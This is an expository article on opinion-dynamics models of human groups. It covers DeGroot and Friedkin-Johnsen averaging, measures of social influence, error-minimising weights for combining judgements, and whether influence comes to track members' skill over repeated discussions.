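# How influence among group members changes over repeated discussions, and whether it comes to match their skill

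## Influence weights and repeated discussion

Social influence is the change that one member's judgement produces in the judgements of the others. Many groups keep the same members for a long time and deal with one question after another. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) give school boards, university committees, panels of appeal judges and company boards as examples. Members of such groups have time to learn whose judgement deserves trust. Psychologists, statisticians and control engineers study how much weight members give one another's judgements, how these weights change with experience, and whether influence goes to the members who are usually right.

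An *influence weight* is how far one member moves towards another's judgement. With a weight of 0, the listener ignores the other person; with a weight of 1, the listener adopts the other's judgement; and with a weight of 0.3, the listener closes 30% of the gap between their judgements. The symbol w_ij is the weight that member i gives to member j. The order of the letters matters because influence need not be mutual, and papers differ in the order they use. The *self-weight*, w_ii, is the weight that member i gives to their own judgement. All the weights together make up the *influence network*, which can be a table (a matrix) with one row per member or a drawing with weighted arrows.

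A member's *social power* is the share of the group's final judgement that comes from that member's initial judgement. Unlike an influence weight, it includes indirect influence, so a member whom only one colleague listens to can still have a lot of power if everybody listens to that colleague.

*Skill* is the accuracy of a member's independent judgements on the kind of task at hand. For numerical estimates, Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, treat each first judgement as a random draw centred on the truth, so an expert is someone whose draws have a small variance. This definition leaves out consistent bias, a common kind of error that variance does not measure, such as always guessing 10% too high.

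### One speaker at a time

Judgements can move in a very simple way: one person speaks, and each listener moves part of the way towards the speaker. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, simulated groups of three that work like this. In each speaking round their program picks a speaker at random, and every listener applies the same rule:

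new judgement = old judgement + weight × (speaker's judgement − old judgement)

Suppose the three members start at 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8, the truth is 0, and everyone gives everyone else a weight of 0.3. The second member speaks. The first member is 0.3 above the speaker, so they move down by 30% of that gap (0.09) and end at 0.51. The third member is 1.1 below the speaker, so they move up by 0.33 and end at −0.47. The speaker has heard nothing new and stays at 0.3.

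If the third member speaks next, the others hear −0.47, which is a weighted average of the third member's own first judgement (70%) and the second member's (30%). When the first member moves towards −0.47, the second member therefore influences them a little more, but indirectly, since the first member hasn't heard the second member again.

The order of speakers matters too. After the single round above, the average of the three judgements is 0.11, and the second member's first judgement accounts for 53% of it, even though all the weights are equal. In simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, people who spoke early in a discussion also had more effect on its outcome.

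Their illustration also shows how much the network matters. With all weights at 0.3, the three members settle near 0.2 after ten speaking rounds. When the first member has more influence than the other two, the same opening judgements and speaking order lead to about 0.6, three times as far from the truth. One limitation is that the model attaches weights only to people, not to arguments, so a member whom the others ignore cannot win them over with one good point.

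### Everyone averages at once

DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, described a process in which all members revise their judgements at the same time. Each member's new judgement is a weighted average of all the current judgements, including the member's own, and the weights each member uses add up to 1. DeGroot, a statistician, wanted a way to combine experts' probability estimates. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace a special case of the rule to the psychologist John French, who used it in 1956 to define social power.

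In their three-member example, members 1 and 3 listen to themselves and to member 2, while member 2 listens to everybody.

| | Weight on member 1 | Weight on member 2 | Weight on member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 gives | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Member 2 gives | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Member 3 gives | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the same opening judgements as before (0.6, 0.3 and −0.8), one round of averaging gives 0.45, 0.03 and −0.25. A second round gives 0.24, 0.08 and −0.11, and the members eventually agree on 0.07. Although member 1 gives member 3 no weight, after two rounds one sixth of member 1's judgement comes from member 3's first judgement, through member 2.

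A member's power is their share in the group's final judgement of 0.07. Members have more power when powerful members listen to them. To calculate a member's power, each person's power is multiplied by the weight they give that member, and the results are added up across the group. Power is defined in terms of other members' power because the group reaches the same final judgement whether the calculation starts from the opening judgements or from the judgements one round later. The members' shares in the final judgement must therefore stay the same when they are multiplied by the weight matrix once.

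Write p_1, p_2 and p_3 for the three members' power. The requirement is

p_j = p_1·w_1j + p_2·w_2j + p_3·w_3j for each member j, with p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1.

For member 1 this gives p_1 = p_1/2 + p_2/3, so p_1 is two thirds of p_2, and so is p_3. The three must add up to 1, so they are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A list of numbers that stays the same when multiplied by a matrix in this way is a *left eigenvector* of the matrix (with eigenvalue 1), which is why papers in the field describe social power as an eigenvector. The final judgement is therefore 2/7 × 0.6 + 3/7 × 0.3 − 2/7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07.

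Not every network leads to agreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if all self-weights are above zero, the group reaches consensus exactly when at least one member's judgement can influence everyone else, directly or through a chain of listeners. Two people who give themselves no weight and each other full weight will swap judgements for ever. Two people with a self-weight of 1 never change their judgements, and a third person who listens equally to both ends up halfway between them.

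### Members who stay attached to their first opinion

DeGroot's rule produces agreement too easily. In the 1960s Robert Abelson, who worked on similar models, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a group that stays divided. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave a now-standard answer in 1990. In each round of their model, a member combines the weighted average of current judgements with their own initial judgement. The member's susceptibility, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the average. A member with a susceptibility of 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and a member with a susceptibility of 0 never changes their judgement.

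Friedkin and colleagues set a member's susceptibility to 1 minus their self-weight. A member with a high self-weight then resists change in two ways, because their current opinion counts for more in the average and their first opinion also keeps more weight. Proskurnikov and Tempo let susceptibility and self-weight vary independently, since a person's fixed view may come from outside the group.

Attachment to first opinions can reverse who has power. With the matrix above and susceptibilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, the three members' judgements now settle at 0.44, 0.11 and −0.50. Because there is no common final judgement, a member's social power is the average share of their first judgement in everybody's final judgements. The three members have powers of 6/17, 5/17 and 6/17, so member 2, who had the most power under DeGroot's rule, now has the least. A central position still helps member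 2, but the other two hold on to their first opinions more firmly, and each of those opinions keeps a large share in at least one final judgement.

This variant also has the better experimental record. *Countering Election Sway*, a 2025 paper on opinion models, justifies its choice of model by citing a remark by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that only the Friedkin-Johnsen model has gone through a sustained series of experiments with people. Those experiments test the model's predictions of how opinions change, not whether the weights match the members' skill.

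### Two time scales

So far we have considered a single discussion, in which the weights stay fixed. When the group takes up a new question, members form new judgements but keep their existing views of one another. Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019) describe the usual way to model this in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*. The matrix of weights stays constant while the group discusses a topic and changes from one topic to the next, so the weights change more slowly than the judgements.

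Several mechanisms can cause the slow change. In simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, members compare their own error with a peer's after each discussion and raise or lower the weight they give that peer. *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, by Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues, combines DeGroot averaging within each issue with reflected appraisal between issues, in which members adjust their self-weight to the influence they had before.

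"Repeated discussion" sometimes means something else in this literature. Razaq and Altafini analyse a group that discusses the same question repeatedly, starting each time from the final judgements of the previous discussion. The weights never change. Even members who are attached to their first opinions eventually agree, because each new discussion resets what counts as the first opinion. They reach agreement without learning anything about anyone's skill. In the three-member example, the final shares of influence are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11.

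Treating the weights as constant within a discussion is a simplification, since a member who makes an obvious mistake in the first minute may well lose influence before the tenth. It works best when discussions are short and members get evidence about skill only at the end, as in experiments that reveal the correct answer after each question.

Friedkin and colleagues followed 30 groups through 15 issues each, asking how confident someone should be of success before taking a risky option with a high payoff. Because such questions have no correct answer, the experiment can show that influence shifts over a series of issues, but not whether it shifts towards the more skilled members.

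### How researchers measure weights

Nobody can observe an influence weight directly, and the methods in use capture somewhat different things.

One way to measure influence is to ask group members to report it. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, had 31 teams of four answer 45 trivia questions. Members first answered alone, then discussed the question in a text chat and agreed on a team answer, and then saw the correct one. After every five questions, each member divided 100 imaginary chips according to how much each person, including themselves, had determined their own final answers so far. A member unaffected by the conversation would keep all 100 chips, while one who had dropped their own approach entirely would keep none. Dividing each member's chip counts by 100 gives that member's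 row of an influence matrix.

The chips give a whole matrix of influence weights with little effort, but they depend on members' memory and self-knowledge. People may not know what changed their mind, and they may give chips to the teammate they respect most rather than the one who persuaded them. Members also allocate the chips for all past questions together, so a sudden loss of trust shows up late and looks smaller than it was.

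Another method is to record a judgement before and after advice and compute how far the person moved:

weight = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

In the speaking round above, the first member's move from 0.6 to 0.51 after hearing 0.3 implies a weight of 0.3 on the advice. The formula infers this weight from behaviour, so it doesn't rely on introspection. It fails when the advice equals the first judgement, because it then divides by zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. After a free discussion among four people, it shows how much a member moved in total but not who caused the movement. Askarisichani and colleagues note that other experimenters use it to measure the weight a person keeps on their own answer.

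In some experiments, participants can also choose whose answers to see, and researchers measure a member's influence by their number of followers. These choices are easy to count and quickly reflect changes in trust. But following someone is a yes-or-no decision, so it shows whose answers a participant looks at but gives little indication of how far they then change their own. A participant may even follow a rival just to check their own answer.

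### Agreement, accuracy and action

Three questions about a group's influence network are easily confused: whether the members agree on who is skilled, whether they are right, and whether they act on that view when they form their judgements.

A group can agree on who is most influential even if that person is not the most skilled. In the trivia experiment, Askarisichani and colleagues report, about 74% of the teams came to name the same person as the most influential, and in another 23% two people shared the top position. But across individuals, the correlation between the share of questions a person answered correctly alone and the influence that teammates reported receiving from them was only 0.35, which means that differences in skill account for roughly an eighth of the differences in influence.

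In some teams, influence matched skill much better than this suggests. In one, the member who answered 70% of the questions correctly alone, compared with 58%, 49% and 36% for the others, was clearly the most influential from early on. The two results are also on different scales, and part of the mismatch may arise because when four people are about equally skilled, there is little difference for influence to reflect. Still, near-unanimous agreement about who leads is weak evidence that the group has picked the right person.

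Members may not act on their appraisals of one another. A member may know that a colleague is better at the task and still keep their own answer, out of pride or because they feel responsible for it. Another may defer to a manager whose judgement they privately think poor. The chips cannot separate these cases, because members use them to report only influence, and Askarisichani and colleagues use "influence" and "appraisal" interchangeably. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask members how accurate they think each colleague is and separately measure how far they move towards that colleague's judgement.

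## The weights that would minimise error, given members' skills

To judge whether influence in a group matches skill, researchers need to know which weights would make the final judgement most accurate. These weights are the members' shares in that judgement, or their social power. If researchers know everyone's skill, they can calculate the best shares, using one formula for numerical estimates and another for yes-or-no answers.

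### Independent estimates

Suppose that nobody is biased and that the members' errors are unrelated. Member j's errors have a standard deviation of σ_j, which is roughly their typical size, and a variance of σ_j². If member j has a share a_j in the final judgement, and the shares add up to 1, the variance of the group's error is

V = a_1²σ_1² + a_2²σ_2² + … + a_n²σ_n²

Now move a tiny bit of share from member 2 to member 1. For each unit moved, V rises by 2a_1σ_1² and falls by 2a_2σ_2². If these amounts differ, a small move in one direction or the other makes the group more accurate. At the best shares no such improvement is possible, so a_jσ_j² must be the same for everyone, which means that each share is proportional to 1/σ_j²:

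a_j = (1/σ_j²) ÷ (1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² + … + 1/σ_n²)

Statisticians call this *inverse-variance weighting*. A member whose errors are typically twice as large as a colleague's gets a quarter of the colleague's share.

Suppose the errors of two group members have a standard deviation of 1 and those of a third have a standard deviation of 5. The error of the equal average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 25)/9 = 3 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the group would do better to use the estimate of either good member alone. The best weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, which reduce the standard deviation to 0.70. Leaving out the third member gives 0.71. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from noticing that the third member is much worse, rather than from finding the exact weights.

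Many influence networks produce the same shares. If all three members give weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, they agree after one round of averaging. Under DeGroot's rule, any other network that leads to this distribution of social power eventually reaches the same estimate. The three-member network in the previous section, with powers of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, would minimise error if member 2's variance were two thirds of each of the others'. For groups whose members speak in turn, Moussaïd and colleagues used simulations to search for the best three-person networks.

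### Shared errors

Colleagues who read the same reports or trained in the same place tend to make the same mistakes, so the best shares depend on how their errors are correlated as well as how large they are. By a more general form of the earlier argument, every member's error has the same covariance with the group's error at the best shares. In matrix notation these shares are Σ⁻¹**1** ÷ (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**), where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the members' errors and **1** is a column of ones. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 50 years of research, traces the solution to Bates and Granger, who worked it out for pairs of forecasts in 1969. Newbold and Granger extended it to larger numbers of forecasts in 1974.

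For two members whose errors have a correlation of ρ, Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the formula as

a_1 = (1 − ρσ_1/σ_2) ÷ (1 + (σ_1/σ_2)² − 2ρσ_1/σ_2)

with the rest going to member 2. Let member 1 have a standard deviation of 1 and member 2 a standard deviation of 2. If their errors are unrelated, member 2 gets a share of 0.2. With a correlation of 0.5 member 2 gets nothing, and with a correlation of 0.8 the share is −0.33. A negative share makes sense because member 2 now mostly makes member 1's mistakes in exaggerated form. If member 2's estimate is above member 1's, both are probably too high, and the group should move away from member 2. Members who only ever average one another's judgements cannot do this, and the best they can do is to ignore member 2.

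When members' errors are correlated, the least accurate member can also need the largest weight. Suppose that two members' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, while a third member's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 and are uncorrelated with theirs. The weights that minimise error are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. The two more accurate members should have more influence combined, but each should have less than the third because their errors partly overlap.

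Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) similarly conclude, in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, that adding a less skilled member who thinks differently can help a group more than adding a skilled one who thinks like everyone else. A group gains most over its individual members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. They also find that a weighted average almost always beats relying on the best member, even if the members are biased. The exception is a task on which the group can identify its best member with certainty.

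Reweighting does little to correct a bias that everyone shares. If all the members guess 10% too high on average, any weighted average of their guesses will also be 10% too high on average. Subtracting each person's average past error before combining the estimates corrects for this, and Huang and colleagues describe it as a common first step.

### Yes-or-no questions

On a yes-or-no question, skill is the probability p that a member answers correctly. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that the group is most likely to be right if it holds a weighted vote in which each member's weight is

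log(p/(1 − p))

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the member's odds of being right, so researchers call these *log-odds weights*. The result requires that members answer independently and that both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand.

The rule follows from comparing how probable the votes are under each answer. Suppose Ann, who is right 90% of the time, votes yes, and Bob, who is right 60% of the time, votes no. If yes is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If no is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Yes is therefore six times as likely, which equals Ann's odds of being right (9) divided by Bob's (1.5). With more voters, the group multiplies the odds of everyone who voted yes, does the same for everyone who voted no, and picks the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the comparison becomes a vote weighted by the logarithm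 of each member's odds.

The group should follow Ann over five people like Bob, whose combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, but not over six. A member who is right half the time has odds of 1 and a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is usually right.

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) has an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and others who are right 60% of the time. With three of the weaker voters, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the strong voters. If each strong voter has three votes and each weak voter has one, the group is right 92.7% of the time. These weights produce the same decisions as the log-odds weights of 2.20 and 0.41, because in both cases the strong voters win if they agree, and otherwise the weak voters decide. Weights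 affect the result only by determining which coalitions can win, so quite different sets of weights may be equally good.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

These formulas require the members' true skills, but a group can only estimate those from past records. Forecasters have known for decades that weights estimated this way often do worse than a plain average, even though taking account of accuracy should improve the result. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. Wang and colleagues describe many studies in which the plain average beat more sophisticated weightings, and in the M4 forecasting competition a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly data.

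The usual explanation is estimation error. If two members are equally skilled and their errors are independent and normally distributed, equal weights are best, but chance will make one member's record look better than the other's. If the group uses inverse-variance weights estimated from n past questions, the variance of its error is higher than that of the equal average by a fraction 1/(n + 1), or about 9% after ten questions. Estimated weights beat equal weights only if the real difference in skill is large enough to make up for this noise. After ten questions, one member's typical error must be about a third larger than the other's. If it is twice as large, estimated weights are clearly better.

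Correlations between members' errors make the best weights much harder to estimate. A group of five must estimate five variances and ten correlations, and Huang and colleagues note that small mistakes in these can push weights below 0 or above 1. In studies that Wang and colleagues review, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to allow for them.

Weighted combinations may also rarely show a clear advantage over the plain average because members' skills change, so their past record is out of date. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue instead that the usual way of producing combined forecasts leaves statistical tests with little power to detect when weighting helps, which favours the plain average. They find that more efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible. A small group with a short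 record has a simpler problem, because its weights are mostly noise.

### How long a record does a group need?

Suppose one member is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and their answers are independent. After n questions, the better member is ahead by 0.1n correct answers on average. The variance of the lead is n × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.45n, so its standard deviation is 0.67√n. The ratio of the expected lead to its standard deviation therefore grows only in proportion to √n.

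| Questions answered | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the worse member looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 in 4 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.7 | 1 in 15 |

The chances come from a normal approximation, which in effect counts half of all ties as errors. Teams in Askarisichani and colleagues' experiment answered 45 questions, so even at the end, a member with perfect memory would sometimes have ranked two such teammates in the wrong order. In practice, some questions are hard for everybody, so members' results rise and fall together, which makes the comparison a little more reliable.

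A mistake of this kind can lower accuracy by more than the right weights would have raised it. If a third member joins who is also right 60% of the time, the log-odds rule lets the 70% member decide alone, because that member's odds of 2.33 are slightly higher than the product of the other two's odds, 2.25. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a simple majority. If the group instead follows whoever has the best record after 20 questions, it picks the right person only about 61% of the time, and its accuracy falls to about 66%.

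Perfect records are particularly misleading because they produce infinite weights. Someone who has answered five out of five questions correctly, for example, has estimated odds of 5 to 0. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, compare the raw log-odds with two alternatives. A cruder rule sets each weight to the observed accuracy minus one half, so no weight can exceed 0.5. A Bayesian rule starts from a prior belief about accuracy. In its simplest form, this amounts to adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to each record, so the member with five correct answers has odds of 6 to 1.

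In simulations with five experts, the raw log-odds weights beat the crude rule only once each expert had a record of about 13 past answers, in a case chosen to make the difference between the rules large. When the experts' accuracies were random, it took about 60. In that case the Bayesian rule beat both at every record length, partly because its prior belief was correct.

For numerical estimates, Huang and colleagues developed a test of whether past records are long enough to justify weighting judges unequally. In an example, they simulated ten judgements from each of two judges, one with errors twice as large as the other's. The test did not reject equal weights (p = 0.34), although the true best weights would cut the variance of the combined error by more than a third. In professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, they found that about 32 judgements per forecaster were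 enough to trust the estimated best weights for inflation and about 48 for unemployment, but few committees keep records that long.

### Select crowds

A group can also use its records more cautiously, by choosing a few members who seem good and giving them equal weight. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, using 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators. They compared each strategy's error with that of the average individual. The table's figures for small crowds are averages over sizes from two to ten members.

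| Strategy | Reduction in error, laboratory | Reduction in error, economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Follow the member with the best overall record | 25% | 10% |
| Follow the member who did best last time | 12% | 15% |
| Average a small crowd with the best overall records | 42% | 24% |
| Average a small crowd who did best last time | 34% | 26% |

Following a single star did worse than averaging everyone in both kinds of data, while small crowds did about as well as the full average or slightly better. A small crowd is less sensitive to mistakes because the group only has to find some of its better members, and their errors still partly cancel out. The best size varied. In the laboratory data, a crowd chosen on its overall record needed seven members to beat the full average, and no crowd chosen on the last question alone did so. In their 2014 article, *The Wisdom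 of Select Crowds*, the same researchers recommended crowds of five after analysing 90 data sets.

The most accurate member of a group often does not stay the most accurate for long. In the second half of 2005, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 forecasters. In the next half-year, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

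People nevertheless tend to rely on the one or few judges who seem best. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students forecast interest rates over 24 periods by relying on 11 economists, whose latest errors they could see. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked a single economist 80% of the time. Other students could also combine any economists they liked. They mostly combined a few, often just two, and did slightly better than the first group. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11.

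Weighting by skill can still work with enough data and a suitable measure. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured how much each of 1,233 people contributed to the crowd's accuracy on almost 200 current events. They weighted the positive contributors and dropped the rest. This was more accurate than equal weights or weights based on each person's own accuracy, presumably in part because someone who is accurate but repeats what everyone else thinks contributes little.

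### What "tracking skill" can mean

When researchers say that influence tracks skill, they may mean that more skilled members have more influence, that influence is proportional to skill, or that the weights minimise the group's error.

A correct ranking is the easiest to achieve, but it can still leave the group's error much larger than necessary. In the group with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5, shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are in the right order, but the group's error has a standard deviation of 1.15, compared with a minimum of 0.70.

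Whether weights are proportional to skill depends on how one measures skill. If skill is the inverse of the variance, proportional weights are the best weights for independent estimates. If it is the inverse of the standard deviation, the same group ends up with 0.79. On yes-or-no questions, weights proportional to accuracy are much too equal. They produce a tie when two members who are right 90% of the time disagree with three who are right 60% of the time, although the odds are 24 to 1 that the two are right.

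The weights that minimise error do not always follow the order of members' accuracy. If two accurate members make the same mistakes as each other, a less accurate third member may deserve more influence than either. An observer who looked only at individual accuracy would wrongly conclude that a group using these weights had misjudged its members.

These differences matter when interpreting experiments, which often report a correlation between influence and accuracy, such as the 0.35 in the trivia teams. A correlation shows whether influence rises with skill, but not whether it rises enough to minimise error. In the group with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5, influence shares of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 are perfectly correlated with skill, but the standard deviation of the group's error is 1.67, only slightly below the 1.73 of the equal average.

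## Updating weights by comparing results after each discussion

Committee members are more likely to remember who came closest to the right answer last time, and listen to that person a little more, than to calculate one another's error variances. In 2018 Moussaïd and colleagues turned this habit into an exact rule and simulated groups of three that followed it. The groups could reach the weights that minimise error, but only if members judged their peers' results somewhat harshly.

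### The rule

After a discussion in which members speak one at a time, the group learns the correct answer. For each peer j, member i then compares the error of i's own initial estimate with the error of the first estimate j spoke aloud.

- If j's spoken error + α < i's initial error, w_ij goes up by a fixed step.
- Otherwise, w_ij goes down by the same step.

The margin α represents the *discounting of peers*, the tendency to underrate a peer's performance relative to one's own. If α is 0, a peer only has to be closer to the truth than member i was to avoid losing weight. If α is 0.1, a peer who was closer by only 0.05 still loses weight. Members start with the same default weight for everyone, and all weights stay between 0 and 1.

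Member i has to use j's first spoken estimate because j's initial estimate is private. By the time j speaks, j may already have moved towards earlier speakers. In the earlier example, the three members start at 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8, the truth is 0 and all weights are 0.3. Member 2 speaks first and says 0.3, then member 3 says −0.47, and finally member 1 says 0.22. The table shows what each member then concludes about the others.

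| Who judges whom | Own initial error | Peer's spoken error | Peer's initial error | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judges 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | up | up | up |
| 1 judges 3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.80 | up | up | down |
| 2 judges 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.60 | up | down | down |
| 2 judges 3 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.80 | down | down | down |
| 3 judges 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 | up | up | up |
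| 3 judges 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | up | up | up |

Without a margin, five of the six weights rise, and two of those increases are mistakes. Member 2 started closest to the truth but now gives more weight to member 1. Member 1's initial error was twice as large, and member 1 improved only by listening. A margin of 0.1 prevents this mistake, and a margin of 0.2 also prevents member 1's mistake about member 3.

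### The best networks for groups of three

To test the rule, Moussaïd and colleagues first needed to know the best weights for this kind of discussion. They simulated good members, whose initial estimates had a standard deviation of 1, and bad members, with a standard deviation of 5. They defined the group's error as the average of its members' final errors.

| Group | Best weights found |
|---|---|
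| Three equally skilled members | Everyone gives everyone else about 0.2 |
| Two good, one bad | The good members give each other about 0.2 and the bad one 0; the bad member gives each good one about 0.7 |
| One good, two bad | The bad members give the good one 0.9 and each other 0.5; the good member gives them both 0 |

These figures are rough. A group of three has six weights, and the researchers tried the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for each, which makes 46,656 networks. They simulated 5,000 discussions with each network and averaged the weights of the 30 best networks. The averaging produced values such as 0.7 and 0.9, which they never tried. The 0.5 that two bad members give each other may mean very little. When both give the good member 0.9, how much they listen to each other hardly matters, and a weight that hardly matters averages about 0.5, the middle of the range.

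Equals should give each other a weight of 0.2 rather than a third because they hear one another in turn. If all weights are w, each speaking round multiplies every gap between members by 1 − w and moves the group's average towards the speaker by w times the speaker's distance from it. High weights therefore let the first speakers dominate, and at a weight of 1 everybody adopts the first speaker's estimate. If the weights are very low, members are still far apart when the discussion ends.

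The best compromise depends on how long the discussion lasts. For three equally skilled members, the weight that minimises the average squared error is about 0.25 with five speaking rounds, 0.17 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. Members should move less at each turn when the discussion is longer, so 0.2 doesn't suit every group of equally skilled members.

### The weights after 100 discussions

Moussaïd and colleagues then let the weights change over 100 discussions, with the margin α set at values from 0 to 2. When α was 0, members ended up giving each other too much weight. In all four kinds of group, from three good members to three bad ones, the error was lowest at some positive α and rose again as α increased further. With a margin of 0.1, groups with two or three good members reached networks close to the best ones. Groups with two or three bad members needed a margin of about 1.

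The best margin differs because α is in the same units as the estimates. A good member is wrong by 0.8 on average and a bad one by 4, so a margin of 0.1 is an eighth of a good member's average error, while a margin of 1 is a quarter of a bad member's. Members would need to know roughly how large the errors on a task are to tell how much discounting is useful.

Groups of mixed skill gained from learning even without discounting. After enough discussions, they did better than the plain average of their initial estimates because they had learned whom to follow. Groups of equally skilled members did worse than the plain average. They had no skill differences to discover, yet the discussion gave some members' estimates more influence than others'.

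### Why some discounting helps

Moussaïd and colleagues attribute the benefit of discounting to the difference between initial and spoken estimates. A spoken estimate already includes part of what others said, so it is usually better than the speaker's initial one. Members who judge a speaker's skill by it will overrate their peers, and discounting compensates for this.

The explanation requires that people become more accurate by listening. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024), an analysis of data from several experiments, supports this. Participants were more likely to improve or stay the same than to become less accurate, regardless of how they communicated. In unstructured discussion, individuals were likely to improve even when the group's average got worse.

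But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rule would give equally skilled members too much weight even if every initial estimate were public. With α at 0, two equally skilled members would each win half of the comparisons. The weight between them would vary at random and average 0.5 over a long series, well above 0.2. Speaking late makes members look more accurate, which raises the average further.

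Requiring a peer to win by a margin lowers the weight that peer receives. With α at 0.1, a good member whose initial estimate is public beats another good member by enough only about 45% of the time, so weights between equals tend to fall. With α at 2, this happens only about 1% of the time, so members give each other almost no weight and their errors no longer cancel out.

Discounting therefore corrects two separate problems. A group could solve the first by having everyone write down an estimate before the discussion and comparing those estimates afterwards. The second comes from the rule, which raises and lowers weights without a target weight for equally good peers.

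### Counting wins

The rule counts how often a peer wins but not by how much. If a peer wins a share P of the comparisons, the expected change in the weight after each discussion is

step × (2P − 1)

The weight drifts towards 1 when P is above one half and towards 0 when P is below one half. The weights of a slightly better peer and a far better peer therefore drift towards the same maximum, but the far better peer's weight gets there faster and stays closer to it.

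Suppose members compare initial estimates, their errors are independent and normally distributed around the truth, and α is 0. The chance that peer j beats member i is then (2/π) × arctan(σ_i/σ_j), where σ is the standard deviation of each person's errors. The table shows the long-run average weight calculated from this formula, with steps of 0.05. The last column shows the inverse-variance weight, which would minimise error if the two people averaged their estimates once.

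| Peer's typical error, relative to one's own | Comparisons the peer wins | Long-run average weight | Best weight for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 87% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Half | 70% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Four fifths | 57% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| The same | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 times | 43% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Twice | 30% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The rule gives more weight to the more accurate person but exaggerates moderate differences in accuracy. If a peer's typical error is four fifths of one's own, their opinions deserve similar weight, but the rule leads to a weight of 0.85 for the peer. Smaller steps make the exaggeration worse because good and bad luck even out over many of them, and the drift then moves the weight closer to the end of the scale.

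Counting wins can even give more weight to the less accurate person. For example, if a peer's error is 0.5 on four questions out of five and 10 on the fifth, and a member's error is always 1, the peer wins 80% of the comparisons. The member's weight on the peer therefore moves towards 1, although the peer's average error of 2.4 is more than twice the member's own. The 2018 simulations could not reveal this problem because they drew all errors from normal distributions, in which the person who wins more often is also more accurate.

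The comparisons also depend on the weights. If members ignore one another, everyone's first spoken estimate is their initial one, and equally skilled members each win half of their comparisons. Once members start to listen, late speakers improve their estimates before they speak, so they win more than half of their comparisons and gain weight, which makes the next late speakers look even better. With α at 0, nothing pushes the weights between equally skilled members back down to 0.2.

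### The advantage of speaking late

A member who stays silent for the first few rounds can use what the others say to give a better estimate than they could have made alone. Moussaïd and colleagues tested the effect of speaking late by varying the round in which one member first spoke. The later that member first spoke, the more weight the others gave them after 100 discussions. A margin of 0.1 reduced this *late-speaker effect* but did not remove it.

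The late-speaker effect is compatible with early speakers' greater influence on the current discussion, because members who wait lose influence in that discussion but gain weight for later ones. In the example above, member 2 spoke first and moved both of the others towards 0.3. Member 1 spoke last, when the three judgements were already closer together, but had the best apparent result.

A member who always waits may never get to use this extra weight. If the other weights are all 0.3, the gaps between members shrink to 24% of their original size after four speaking rounds. Someone who first speaks in round five with a weight of 0.6 then moves the listeners by only 14% of the original gap, compared with 30% for someone who speaks in round one with a weight of 0.3. Waiting helps most when a member builds a reputation this way and then speaks early in a discussion that matters to them.

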